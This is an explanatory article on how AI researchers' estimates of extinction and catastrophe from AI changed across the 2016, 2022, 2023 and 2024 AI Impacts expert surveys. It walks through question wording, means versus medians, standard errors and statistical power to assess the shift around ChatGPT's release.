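# How AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe changed between surveys before and after ChatGPT

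## The surveys and the questions they asked

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys of people who publish research on artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate when machines will be able to do different kinds of human work, how quickly the field is moving, and how good or bad the results are likely to be. In the few questions about catastrophe, they estimate the probability that advanced AI will lead to human extinction or something about as bad.

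Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the paper on the 2016 round was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017. The series is useful for tracking changes in opinion mainly because AI Impacts has kept the wording of the questions almost entirely the same. The 2022 round closed a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the 2023 round opened the following autumn. If one compares the right figures, these two rounds come close to a before-and-after measurement of what AI researchers think about catastrophe.

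### Who receives an invitation, and when

AI Impacts collects the names of people who published at certain leading venues in the previous year, searches for their email addresses and writes to them individually. In 2016 and 2022 the sampling frame (the list from which a survey draws its invitees) came from two conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR). It used the same six venues in 2024. "AI researchers" in this series therefore means recent authors at those venues, including doctoral students with a single paper but not engineers who build commercial models and publish nothing.

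AI Impacts reports contacting about 4,271 people for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It had randomly divided the authors in its sampling frame between this survey and another team's, so it contacted only some of them. For the much larger 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected about 21,800 names and found addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 1,607 failed, and the 15% response rate is based on the remaining 18,459. They began announcing the survey on 5 October, invited two small pilot groups on 11 October and everyone else on 15 October, and closed it on 24 October. In October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, also titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers both the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

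The figures for the 2024 round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. The survey team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 for the analysis, the number in the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Round | Field dates | Venues | Invitations | Answers | Publication |
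|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 2017 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 4 August 2022 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 20,066 | 2,778 (15%) | January 2024 (preprint), October 2025 (journal) |
| 2024 | December 2024 | the same six as in 2023 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | September 2026 |

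ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, almost four months after the first closed and a little over ten months before the second began. Grace and colleagues list other developments between the two rounds, including GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chat, the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude, two widely signed open letters about AI safety, and early moves towards regulation in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Any change in the answers between summer 2022 and autumn 2023 therefore cannot be attributed to ChatGPT alone.

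The publication dates can also mislead. AI Impacts published the 2022 results the day after it stopped accepting answers, but the 2024 results were well over a year and a half old when they came out. News stories from autumn 2026 about what AI researchers "now" believe therefore describe opinions from December 2024.

### Four questions about catastrophe

One of the four questions uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

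The **outcome question** reads: "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist ..." Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes. One person might give 20% to "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", 35% to "on balance good", 25% to "more or less neutral", 15% to "on balance bad" and 5% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The catastrophe estimate is the percentage given to "extremely bad", which is 5% in this example.

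The other three questions are more direct. Each of them opens with "What probability do you put on" and contains the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in what stands around that phrase:

- In the **extinction question**, the cause is "future AI advances causing" that result, with no time limit.
- In the **loss-of-control question**, the cause is narrower: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the same result.
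- The **100-year question** has the wording of the extinction question and adds "within the next 100 years" at the end.

None of the three wordings defines disempowerment. The natural reading is a future in which people survive but have permanently lost any real say over what happens to them. A respondent who thinks extinction very unlikely could still give a substantial probability because the question also covers disempowerment, which headlines tend to leave out.

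The outcome question dates from 2016. AI Impacts added the extinction and loss-of-control questions in 2022 to find out what respondents meant when they assigned probability to "extremely bad" outcomes. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the 100-year question among the questions added that year.

| Question | Rounds | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
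| Outcome | all four | 559 | 2,704 |
| Extinction | 2022, 2023, 2024 | 149 | 1,321 |
| Loss-of-control | 2022, 2023, 2024 | 162 | 661 |
| 100-year | 2023, 2024 | not in the survey | 655 |

The number of answers to each question depends on how AI Impacts randomly assigned the questions. In 2023 everyone who got far enough in the survey saw the outcome question, and near the end each respondent saw one of the three direct questions. Roughly half received the extinction question, a quarter the loss-of-control question and a quarter the 100-year question. In 2022 AI Impacts asked only a subset of respondents a direct question, so the pre-ChatGPT figures for these questions come from about 150 people each. Assignment that year was random except for people who had taken part in the 2016 survey or in a similar 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. They received the questions they had answered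 before, so that AI Impacts could compare the same individuals over time.

The 100-year question has answers from 655 of the 2,778 respondents because only some of them saw it. This design has confused some readers, who may suppose that the other three-quarters refused to answer. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it, and 90% answered the most-skipped question. The three direct questions together received 2,637 answers, equal to 95% of the total number of participants.

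Random assignment also means that no one answered more than one of the direct questions. In 2022 the median answer was higher for the loss-of-control question than for the extinction question, even though the loss-of-control question covers fewer ways for things to go wrong. The two medians came from different groups of people, so the difference doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves.

### Which figures belong together

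A comparison across rounds is valid when it uses the same question and the same statistic, means with means and medians with medians. The outcome, extinction and loss-of-control questions can each be compared between 2022 and 2023, and the outcome question can also be compared with 2016. The 100-year question was not asked before ChatGPT, so it can show a change from 2023 to 2024 but not from 2022 to 2023.

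Comparing answers to different questions across surveys produces false trends. The mean for "extremely bad" in the outcome question fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. If the 2022 figure is instead compared with the 2023 mean for the extinction question, 16.2%, there appears to be a rise of about two points.

Answers to the two questions should differ even if they are collected on the same day. Respondents to the outcome question assume that HLMI exists, while respondents to the extinction question also have to weigh whether AI will get that far. The category "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" also covers extremely bad outcomes other than extinction. The answer formats differ too, since the outcome question has respondents divide 100% among five outcomes and the extinction question has them enter a single number.

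Portfolio reports some 2024 results for the extinction question alone and others for the three direct questions pooled, with 1,489 answers in all. The pooled results can be compared with 2023 results only if those combine the same three questions in similar proportions. No equivalent comparison is possible with 2022, because that year's survey asked only two direct questions.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys are well matched, but AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions somewhat between them, so respondents may have seen identically worded questions in a slightly different context. This difference is much smaller than those between ESPAI and other surveys. Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions for their 2019 survey and changed the definition of HLMI. Their median for "extremely bad" was 2%, against ESPAI's 5%, but AI Impacts cautions that these changes make much of their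 data not directly comparable.

### Mean, median and spread

Suppose that nine researchers answer the extinction question, and that their answers, in order of size, are these percentages:

0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 25, 70

The *mean* is the sum divided by the number of people. Here the sum is 135, and 135 divided by 9 is 15%.

The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. Four people gave lower answers than the fifth person and four gave higher ones, so the median is the fifth person's answer, 5%.

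The *interquartile range* is the distance between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way through a list sorted from lowest to highest. With nine people, those are the third answer, 1%, and the seventh, 20%, so the range is 19 percentage points. It measures the spread of the middle half of the answers and isn't affected by the extremes.

The *standard deviation* uses every answer to measure how far answers typically lie from the mean. Here, the squared distances from the mean of 15 add up to 4,036. Dividing by one less than the number of people gives 504.5, and the square root of that is about 22.5 points. The person who said 70% accounts for three-quarters of the sum of squares.

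The invented group resembles the real ones. Answers to the extinction question in 2023 had a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, an interquartile range of 19 points and a standard deviation of 23 points. The mean was about three times the median because a minority of respondents gave much higher estimates than the rest.

The mean and median respond to different changes. If the person at 70% lowers their estimate to 25%, the mean drops from 15% to 10% while the median stays at 5%. If instead the fifth person moves from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only about half a point. People who guess at probabilities like round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% and then jump to 10%. A doubled median may therefore reflect quite a small change of opinion in the middle of the group.

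### How people misread "median 5%"

A median estimate of 5% means that at least half of the group answered 5% or more and at least half answered 5% or less. It is often misread as "5% of researchers expect extinction", but the 5% is the probability that the middle respondent gave, not the share of researchers who expect extinction. In the invented group, one person in nine thinks extinction more likely than not. Once that person moves from 70% to 25%, nobody does, but the median is 5% in both cases.

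Answers to the outcome question varied widely in 2022. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5%, but 48% of respondents gave that outcome at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave it no chance.

People also mistake the median for the mean and say that researchers "on average" saw a 5% risk. In 2023 the mean answer to the extinction question was more than three times that. Both are valid summaries, but a writer who compares the median from one survey with the mean from the next can report a large rise in concern when the answers haven't changed.

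Press coverage can put different kinds of percentages close together, as Portfolio's article on the 2024 round does. For the extinction question, it reports a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. For the three direct questions together, it reports that 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. It also cites an unrelated study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The article keeps these figures separate, and its summary that half of AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more is a fair description of a 10% median. The 10% median can't be meaningfully compared with the 3%, because the first is a probability and the second is a share of people. A hasty reader could mistake both for shares and conclude that one survey found three times as many frightened researchers as the other.

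### Stability, uniform shift or polarization

Opinion could have developed in three broad ways between survey rounds. Under *stability*, researchers as a group hold the same views as before, and the figures differ only slightly because different people answered. Under a *uniform shift*, nearly everyone revises in the same direction by a similar amount. Under *polarization*, groups move further apart, so more answers lie at both ends and fewer in the middle. ChatGPT could have had any of these effects. Some researchers could have taken it as a sign that dangerous systems were closer than they had thought, and others as proof that language models were useful and harmless products.

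The nine invented answers can serve as a first round, with three possible second rounds below them:

| | Answers (%) | Mean | Median | Interquartile range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 25, 70 | 15 | 5 | 19 | 22.5 |
| Stability | 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 30, 65 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 21.3 |
| Uniform shift | 5, 6, 6, 8, 10, 15, 25, 30, 75 | 20 | 10 | 19 | 22.5 |
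| Polarization | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 20, 30, 35, 90 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 29.7 |

The mean rises from 15% to 20% under both the uniform shift and polarization, so the mean alone can't distinguish them. In the other columns, a uniform shift raises the median by the same amount and doesn't change the spread, whereas polarization widens the spread and may not change the median.

Real answers will be less tidy, partly because probabilities cannot go below zero. A quarter of the 2022 respondents already gave "extremely bad" outcomes no chance, so if ChatGPT made them more dismissive, the change would not show up in a survey of this type. Polarization on the sceptical side can only appear as a growing share of answers at or near zero. A wider spread does not prove polarization by itself. If worried researchers became more worried and everyone else's estimates stayed the same, the mean and the standard deviation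 would both rise, but the share of answers at or near zero would not.

On the outcome question, high average probabilities for both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" can come from respondents who are unsure which way things will go, rather than from disagreement between them. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both outcomes. A group made up entirely of such people could produce substantial averages at both extremes even if its members all agreed.

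The totals can also stay the same while many researchers change their estimates. If one researcher goes from 0% to 25% and another goes from 25% to 0%, every figure in the table is unchanged. Surveys of two separate samples cannot detect such offsetting changes, which show up only when the same people answer the question twice.

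## Measuring the change from 2022 to 2023

Researchers' estimates had already begun to shift before ChatGPT. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome on the outcome question was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. But according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the share of respondents who gave such outcomes a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

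Grace and colleagues also report, in the journal version of their paper, that over the same six years the median probability for "extremely good" fell from 20% to 10%, and the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68%. Concern was therefore already growing at the time of the 2022 survey, and the 2023 answers might have differed somewhat from the 2022 ones even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

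### The extinction and loss-of-control questions

The most direct comparison uses the two questions about extinction or disempowerment that AI Impacts asked in both rounds. Grace and colleagues give the means, medians and standard deviations in their preprint, and the rest of the table is calculated from them.

| | Extinction question | Loss-of-control question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean in 2022 | 15.7% (SD 22.1, n = 149) | 20.5% (SD 26.2, n = 162) |
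| Mean in 2023 | 16.2% (SD 23, n = 1,321) | 19.4% (SD 26, n = 661) |
| Median in 2022 and 2023 | 5%, 5% | 10%, 10% |
| Change in the mean | +0.5 points | −1.1 points |
| Standard error of the change | 1.92 points | 2.29 points |
| 95% interval for the change | −3.3 to +4.3 points | −5.6 to +3.4 points |

One mean rose by half a point and the other fell by about one. Each comes from a sample of researchers, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different figure. The *standard error* estimates how much a mean typically varies from one sample to the next. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

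For the extinction question the calculation has four steps:

1. In 2022 the standard error of the mean was 22.1 ÷ √149 = 1.81 points.
2. In 2023 it was 23 ÷ √1,321 = 0.63 points.
3. Both means are uncertain, so the standard error of the change combines the two. One squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root: √(1.81² + 0.63²) = 1.92 points.
4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed change. Here that is 3.8 points either side of +0.5, or −3.3 to +4.3.

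The same steps for the loss-of-control question give standard errors of 2.06 and 1.01 points, a combined standard error of 2.29, and an interval from −5.6 to +3.4. Both intervals include zero, so sampling error alone could easily have produced changes this size.

Different people answered the two questions, so the results can also be pooled. If opinion moved by the same amount on both, the best estimate of the change is −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −3.0 to +2.7. This estimate gives more weight to the more precise figure.

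The unchanged medians are weaker evidence of stability than they look. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%, as did 51% of respondents to the loss-of-control question. Because answers cluster at round numbers, another three or four people in every hundred giving at least 10% would have doubled the median on the extinction question. With only 149 answers in 2022, the margin of error on a share close to one half is about eight percentage points either way. The 2022 median could easily have been 10%, in which case researchers' concern would appear to have halved by 2023.

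### How large a change the surveys could miss

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects a change of a given size if that change happened. Here, a change is detected if the 95% interval excludes zero. With the standard errors above, the probabilities are as follows.

| True change in the mean | Chance of detecting it, extinction question | Chance of detecting it, loss-of-control question |
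|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 18% | 14% |
| 3 points | 35% | 26% |
| 5 points | 74% | 59% |
| 7 points | 95% | 86% |

Studies are usually planned to have 80% power. This comparison would reach that level only if the true change were at least about 5.4 points on the extinction question and 6.4 on the loss-of-control question. A three-point rise would not be trivial, since it would be a fifth of the 2022 mean, but the comparison on the extinction question would fail to detect it about two times out of three.

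Most of this weakness comes from the 2022 survey, which contributes 89% of the variance in the comparison on the extinction question. Even if AI Impacts had surveyed a million people in 2023, the interval would still have extended about 3.5 points on either side of the observed change. AI Impacts would have needed roughly 650 answers to the extinction question in 2022 to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point change.

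Grace and colleagues describe the results for the two years as "very similar", and the answers were. Researchers' opinions may still have changed, but any change in the average was probably smaller than about five points. If the events of those months had raised the average estimate by half, the mean on the extinction question would have risen from 15.7% to about 23.5%, far outside the interval.

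These calculations also treat the respondents as a random sample of the field. They leave out any error from some kinds of researchers being more willing to reply than others, so the real uncertainty is wider than the intervals.

### The fall on the outcome question

The outcome question had 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. Between the two surveys, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

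The standard error of a share depends only on the share and the number of answers. It is 2.1 percentage points for 2022, 0.9 for 2023, and 2.3 for the change between them. The 95% confidence interval for the ten-point fall is about 5.5 to 14.5 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

The published means come without standard deviations, but each mean limits how large its standard deviation can be. Answers with a mean of 14% are most spread out if 14% of people answer 100 and everyone else answers 0, which gives a standard deviation of 34.7 points. For a mean of 9%, the maximum is 28.6 points. Even with these unrealistically wide spreads, the standard error of the change is only 1.6 points, so the five-point fall is more than three standard errors. If the true spread was closer to the 22 or 23 points found on the extinction question, the fall was about five standard errors.

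The median stayed at 5%, so most of the fall in the mean must have come from estimates well above the median. In 2022, 9% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least a 50% chance. In 2023, only about 10% gave it at least a 25% chance.

The mean probability of "extremely good" outcomes fell as well, so this change is not clearly reassuring. Some of the probability appears to have moved from the extremes to the middle of the scale. In AI Impacts' results for 2022, the median was 15% for "more or less neutral" and 10% for "on balance bad". In 2023, respondents in universities and those in industry each gave medians of 20% and 15%.

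### Possible reasons for the fall

The 2023 survey sampled six venues instead of two, but this probably doesn't explain why the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Of the 2023 participants, 58% had published at one of the two original conferences. If their mean had stayed at 14%, the other 42% would have needed a mean of about 2% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. A gap that large between conferences in related fields would be surprising, and Grace and colleagues report that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

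Drop-outs might also explain the fall. Only 73% of participants finished the survey in 2022, against 95% in 2023, and those who quit early in 2022 may have found talk of catastrophe far-fetched. That year, 179 of the 738 participants did not answer the outcome question. If all of them had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6% instead of 14%, still above the 2023 figure. The share giving at least 10% would have been 36% instead of 48%, which is enough to remove the fall in that statistic. But this assumption is extreme, since it requires that none of the 179 would have answered 10% or more.

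Another problem with both explanations is that a less worried sample in the later survey should have lowered the mean on the extinction question too, because AI Impacts assigned the direct questions almost entirely at random. That mean rose by half a point. A five-point fall lies outside the 95% interval for the extinction question and outside the pooled interval for the two direct questions, so the small 2022 sample doesn't easily account for the difference.

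Data cleaning is unlikely to have affected the measured change. Grace and colleagues list the answers they excluded, and nearly all concern dates, such as when a respondent gave a milestone a lower probability in a later year than in an earlier one. They excluded no answers to the outcome question in 2023 and list no exclusions from it for 2022. They removed two answers to the direct questions in 2023 for being below 0 or above 100.

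The format and position of the question are more promising explanations. On the outcome question, respondents who give more probability to "on balance bad" must give less to another outcome, which the direct questions don't require. The 2023 survey also added questions about other risks, and, according to AI Impacts, half the respondents considered everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. Rating the danger of deepfakes first may make it easier to picture a future that is bad but not catastrophic.

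That effect would have to be very strong to explain the whole fall. The half who saw the everyday risks first would have needed a mean of 4% if the other half had kept a mean of 14%. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone can compare the two halves to see how much the order mattered.

There may also have been a real change of opinion that could show up only in answers to the outcome question, because those answers are conditional on HLMI being developed. If researchers had come to think by 2023 that HLMI was more likely to arrive but less likely to end in disaster once it did, the two changes could cancel out on the extinction question while the mean on the outcome question fell.

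This account fits the numbers poorly. To offset a fall from 14% to 9%, the probability that HLMI ever arrives would have to rise by more than half, say from 60% to 93%. Respondents also don't seem to reason this way. If extinction could come about only through HLMI, its overall probability would be its probability given HLMI multiplied by the chance that HLMI arrives, so the overall figure would have to be lower. But in 2023 the mean was higher on the extinction question, at 16.2%, than for "extremely bad" once HLMI exists, at 9%. In 2022 the two means were much closer, at 15.7% and 14%.

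An effect of format or question order therefore seems to be the best single explanation, though there may also have been a modest real change. The direct questions are the better guide to estimates of extinction because they name the event, but the outcome question has far more answers from before ChatGPT. None of the three questions shows a rise in concern larger than sampling error.

Answers to broader questions about AI safety also changed little. The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 68% in 2022 to 70% in 2023. Both surveys also presented the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI system would deliver exactly what its makers asked for, not what they wanted. The share who called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field fell from 58% to 54%. The share who thought it harder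 than other problems in AI was 57% in both years.

### Corrections and the 2024 reanalysis

The journal article of October 2025 has the same figures for the outcome question as the preprint, and it adds the 38% that was accidentally left out of a sentence in the preprint. For the direct questions, both versions report the same numbers of answers and the same medians of 5% and 10%. The journal article shows the means for these questions only in a chart, but the preprint gives the exact means and standard deviations.

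Grace and colleagues did correct at least one result elsewhere. The preprint stated that respondents expected all but four of 39 AI tasks to become feasible within ten years, but listed six exceptions. The journal version has "all but six".

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examined how to turn respondents' answers about timing into a single forecast. This requires fitting a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and both steps call for judgement. AI Impacts announced the work on 16 December 2024 in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, along with open-source code for running other analyses. These choices affect the dates that the survey produces for HLMI, but not the comparison of catastrophe estimates, because taking the mean of a set of percentages requires neither step.

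### Forecasts of HLMI as a check on the survey

If respondents answer carelessly or repeat familiar numbers, a survey might detect only very large changes in opinion. The questions about timing offer a way to test for this problem, since the same people answered them in the same rounds.

Each respondent gives three estimates of when HLMI will arrive, each pairing a number of years with a probability. Some receive the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and supply the years, while others receive the years and supply the probabilities. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. The average curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, thirteen years sooner. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060.

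The analysis used Yuen's test to check whether the change from 2022 to 2023 could be due to chance. The test sets aside a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers in each group and compares the means of the rest, which is useful when some people answer "never" and the analyst has to turn that into a number. Among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, the forecast wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). A little over one of those years is the time that passed between the surveys, and the rest is a change in the forecast. If opinion had stayed the same, a difference this large would almost never arise by chance (p = .0001).

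Other forecasts moved in the same direction, though less uniformly:

- For the automation of all occupations, the 50% date went from 2164 to 2116.
- Of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both rounds, respondents expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later. On average these forecasts moved one year earlier.

So the survey could detect a shift. The extinction question still has limited power because its 2022 sample was small, but the change in timelines allows a rough comparison of scale. The expected wait for HLMI fell by roughly a third, from about 37 years to 24. A one-third rise in the mean on the extinction question would have been 5.2 points, which is above the 95% interval's upper limit of 4.3. On the loss-of-control question, it would have been 6.8 points, compared with an upper limit of 3.4. Average estimates of catastrophe probably didn't rise by nearly as large a proportion as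 timelines shortened.

Researchers can consistently expect HLMI sooner without changing their risk estimates, because neither the extinction question nor the loss-of-control question has a deadline. A researcher who gave extinction a 5% chance when HLMI seemed 37 years away can still give it 5% when HLMI seems 24 years away, unless they think the earlier arrival makes the outcome worse. Shorter timelines should matter more for the 100-year question, because they leave more of the century after HLMI in which a catastrophe could happen, but AI Impacts didn't ask that question in 2022.

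Respondents' views of what would follow HLMI were also stable, even though they seem to have expected HLMI sooner. In both rounds, the median chance they gave of a dramatic acceleration in technological progress was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.

### ChatGPT and the other events of 2023

AI Impacts called the time between the two surveys "an eventful fourteen months", and several events besides the release of ChatGPT could plausibly have changed researchers' estimates of catastrophe.

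GPT-4 followed ChatGPT in March 2023 and was considerably stronger. In the same month the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, and later that year the Center for AI Safety published a statement in which AI experts and public figures expressed concern about the risks. The letter and the statement may have affected answers to the catastrophe questions more directly than any product did, because a researcher who found ChatGPT unremarkable could still raise an estimate on learning that respected colleagues were worried.

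Governments were also beginning to act. The head of Anthropic testified before a United States Senate committee in July 2023, and the governor of California signed an executive order on AI in September. Grace and colleagues mention President Biden's executive order and the British AI Safety Summit among the developments of 2023, but both came after the survey closed on 24 October. Biden signed the order on 30 October, and the summit took place in November. Respondents could have known that both were coming, but not what they would contain.

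New systems and public warnings could have raised estimates of catastrophe while the prospect of regulation lowered them. Average answers that hardly moved could therefore mean either that ChatGPT had no effect or that something else offset its effect.

ChatGPT's effect would usually be isolated by comparing researchers who knew about it with similar researchers who didn't, but few AI researchers can have missed ChatGPT by October 2023, so no such comparison group existed. Timelines shortened suddenly after barely moving for six years, so something in the fourteen months between the surveys probably changed researchers' minds about the pace of progress, but the shift alone isn't enough to determine which event was responsible. AI Impacts didn't run a survey in January 2023, which would have measured opinion after ChatGPT but before GPT-4 and the open letters.

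## Measuring the change in the December 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT. The mean answer to the extinction question rose from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3%, and the median doubled from 5% to 10%. Portfolio points out that as few as three or four researchers in every hundred could have produced the change in the median, which looks large because the median started so low.

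*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania, reports the same mean and median, rounded to 18% and 10%. The 2024 analysis covers only 1,580 respondents, compared with 2,778 in the 2023 round, so its means are probably somewhat less precise. AI Impacts nonetheless describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time.

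### Why the median doubled when the mean rose by two points

People favour round numbers, so very few answers lie between 5% and 10%. The median therefore stays at 5% until more than half of the group answers 10% or more, and then it jumps to 10%.

The table below shows this with 100 invented answers. The first column of figures is the starting point, and the others show the results after a few people change their answers.

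| Answer | Starting point | Four people go from 5% to 10% | Six people go from 20% to 50% | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 1% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% | 18 | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| 10% | 14 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 30% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 8 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Share giving at least 10%** | 47% | 51% | 47% | 51% |
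| **Median** | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| **Mean** | 16.0% | 16.2% | 17.8% | 18.0% |

With 100 answers ranked from lowest to highest, the median is halfway between the 50th and the 51st. At the start, 53 people answer 5% or less, and the median is 5%. After four people move from 5% to 10%, only 49 remain at 5% or below, so the 50th and 51st answers are both 10% and the median rises to 10%. The mean rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

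For the mean to rise by two points, the 100 people's estimates have to rise by a total of 200 percentage points. The four people whose changes double the median contribute 20 of those points. The six who go from 20% to 50% contribute the other 180, but they don't change the median because they were already above it.

The real figures look much like the last column, but the researchers may not have changed their minds in this way. Suppose each person's private estimate rose by two percentage points. Most would still write the same round number as before, but someone who had thought 7% and written 5% would now think 9% and write 10%. A small shift across the whole group would then appear in the data as large jumps by a few people.

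A median this close to the boundary can also drop by chance. If the share giving at least 10% was about 51% in 2024, as it was for the three direct questions together, its margin of error is between three and four percentage points, so another sample from the same population of researchers could easily have had a median of 5%.

### The size of the rise on the extinction question

The standard error of the change depends on the number of answers to the extinction question in 2024 and on their standard deviation. Portfolio gives neither, but the 2023 round allows a reasonable estimate of both. Portfolio reports 1,489 answers to the three direct questions in total, which is 94% of the number of analysed respondents. The figure for 2023 was 95%, so AI Impacts probably gave each respondent one of the three questions again. If half of the answers were to the extinction question, as in 2023, it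 had about 745.

If the standard deviation was also the same as in 2023, 23 points, the standard error is 0.84 points for the 2024 mean and 1.05 points for the change. The 95% interval for the 2.1-point rise then runs from about zero to 4.2. Small changes to the assumptions can move the lower end above or below zero. With a standard deviation of 26 points, the interval is −0.1 to +4.3, and if only a third of respondents saw the question, it is −0.3 to +4.5.

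Smartmania says that 1,489 people answered the extinction question, apparently confusing the total for all three questions with the number for that one. Using 1,489 in the calculation would give an interval from +0.4 to +3.8 and make the rise seem better established than it is.

The comparison can still detect smaller changes than the one between 2022 and 2023. Under the same assumptions, it has 80% power to detect a true change of about three points, rather than 5.4. The improvement comes from a larger baseline, with 1,321 answers from 2023 instead of 149 from 2022.

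The small 2022 sample still limits any comparison with opinion before ChatGPT. From 2022 to 2024, the mean on the extinction question rose by 2.6 points, from 15.7% to 18.3%, with a 95% interval of about −1.3 to +6.5 points. Researchers' average estimate may therefore have risen by as much as 40% of its 2022 level or fallen slightly.

### The three direct questions together

Pooling the direct questions doubles the number of answers but mixes three different probabilities, so the average is useful only for comparing one year with another.

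Portfolio gives a pooled mean of 18.2% for 2024. The 2023 equivalent has to be calculated from the means for the separate questions, which were 16.2% for the extinction question and 19.4% for the loss-of-control question. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, an overview of AI dangers from 2025, cites the mean for the 100-year question, 14.4%, although it describes this as the risk of extinction and omits disempowerment. Each mean counts in proportion to its number of answers:

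(1,321 × 16.2 + 661 × 19.4 + 655 × 14.4) ÷ 2,637 = 16.6%

The pooled mean rose by about 1.6 points. If half of the 2024 answers were to the extinction question, answers to the other two questions averaged about 18.1% that year, compared with 16.9% in 2023. So the average for those two questions probably rose too.

The share of respondents who gave at least 10% is a better measure than the median because it changes gradually as individual answers cross 10%. According to the 2023 paper, as quoted by the popular science site IFLScience, this share was between 41.2% and 51.4%, depending on the question. The quoted wording is a "greater than 10 percent" chance, but this must mean 10% or more. The 51.4% figure is for the loss-of-control question, whose median was exactly 10%, and the median would have been higher if 51.4% of people had given more than 10%. AI Impacts uses "10% or more" in its own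 summary. The distinction matters because so many answers are exactly 10%. At the starting point of the invented example, 47 people give at least 10% but only 33 give more.

Weighted in the same way as the means, the 2023 shares come to 46.7%. The corresponding figure for 2024 was 51%.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, extinction question | 16.2% | 18.3% | +2.1 points | 0.0 to +4.2 |
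| Mean, direct questions pooled | 16.6% | 18.2% | +1.6 points | +0.1 to +3.2 |
| Share giving at least 10%, pooled | 46.7% | 51% | +4.3 points | +1.2 to +7.5 |

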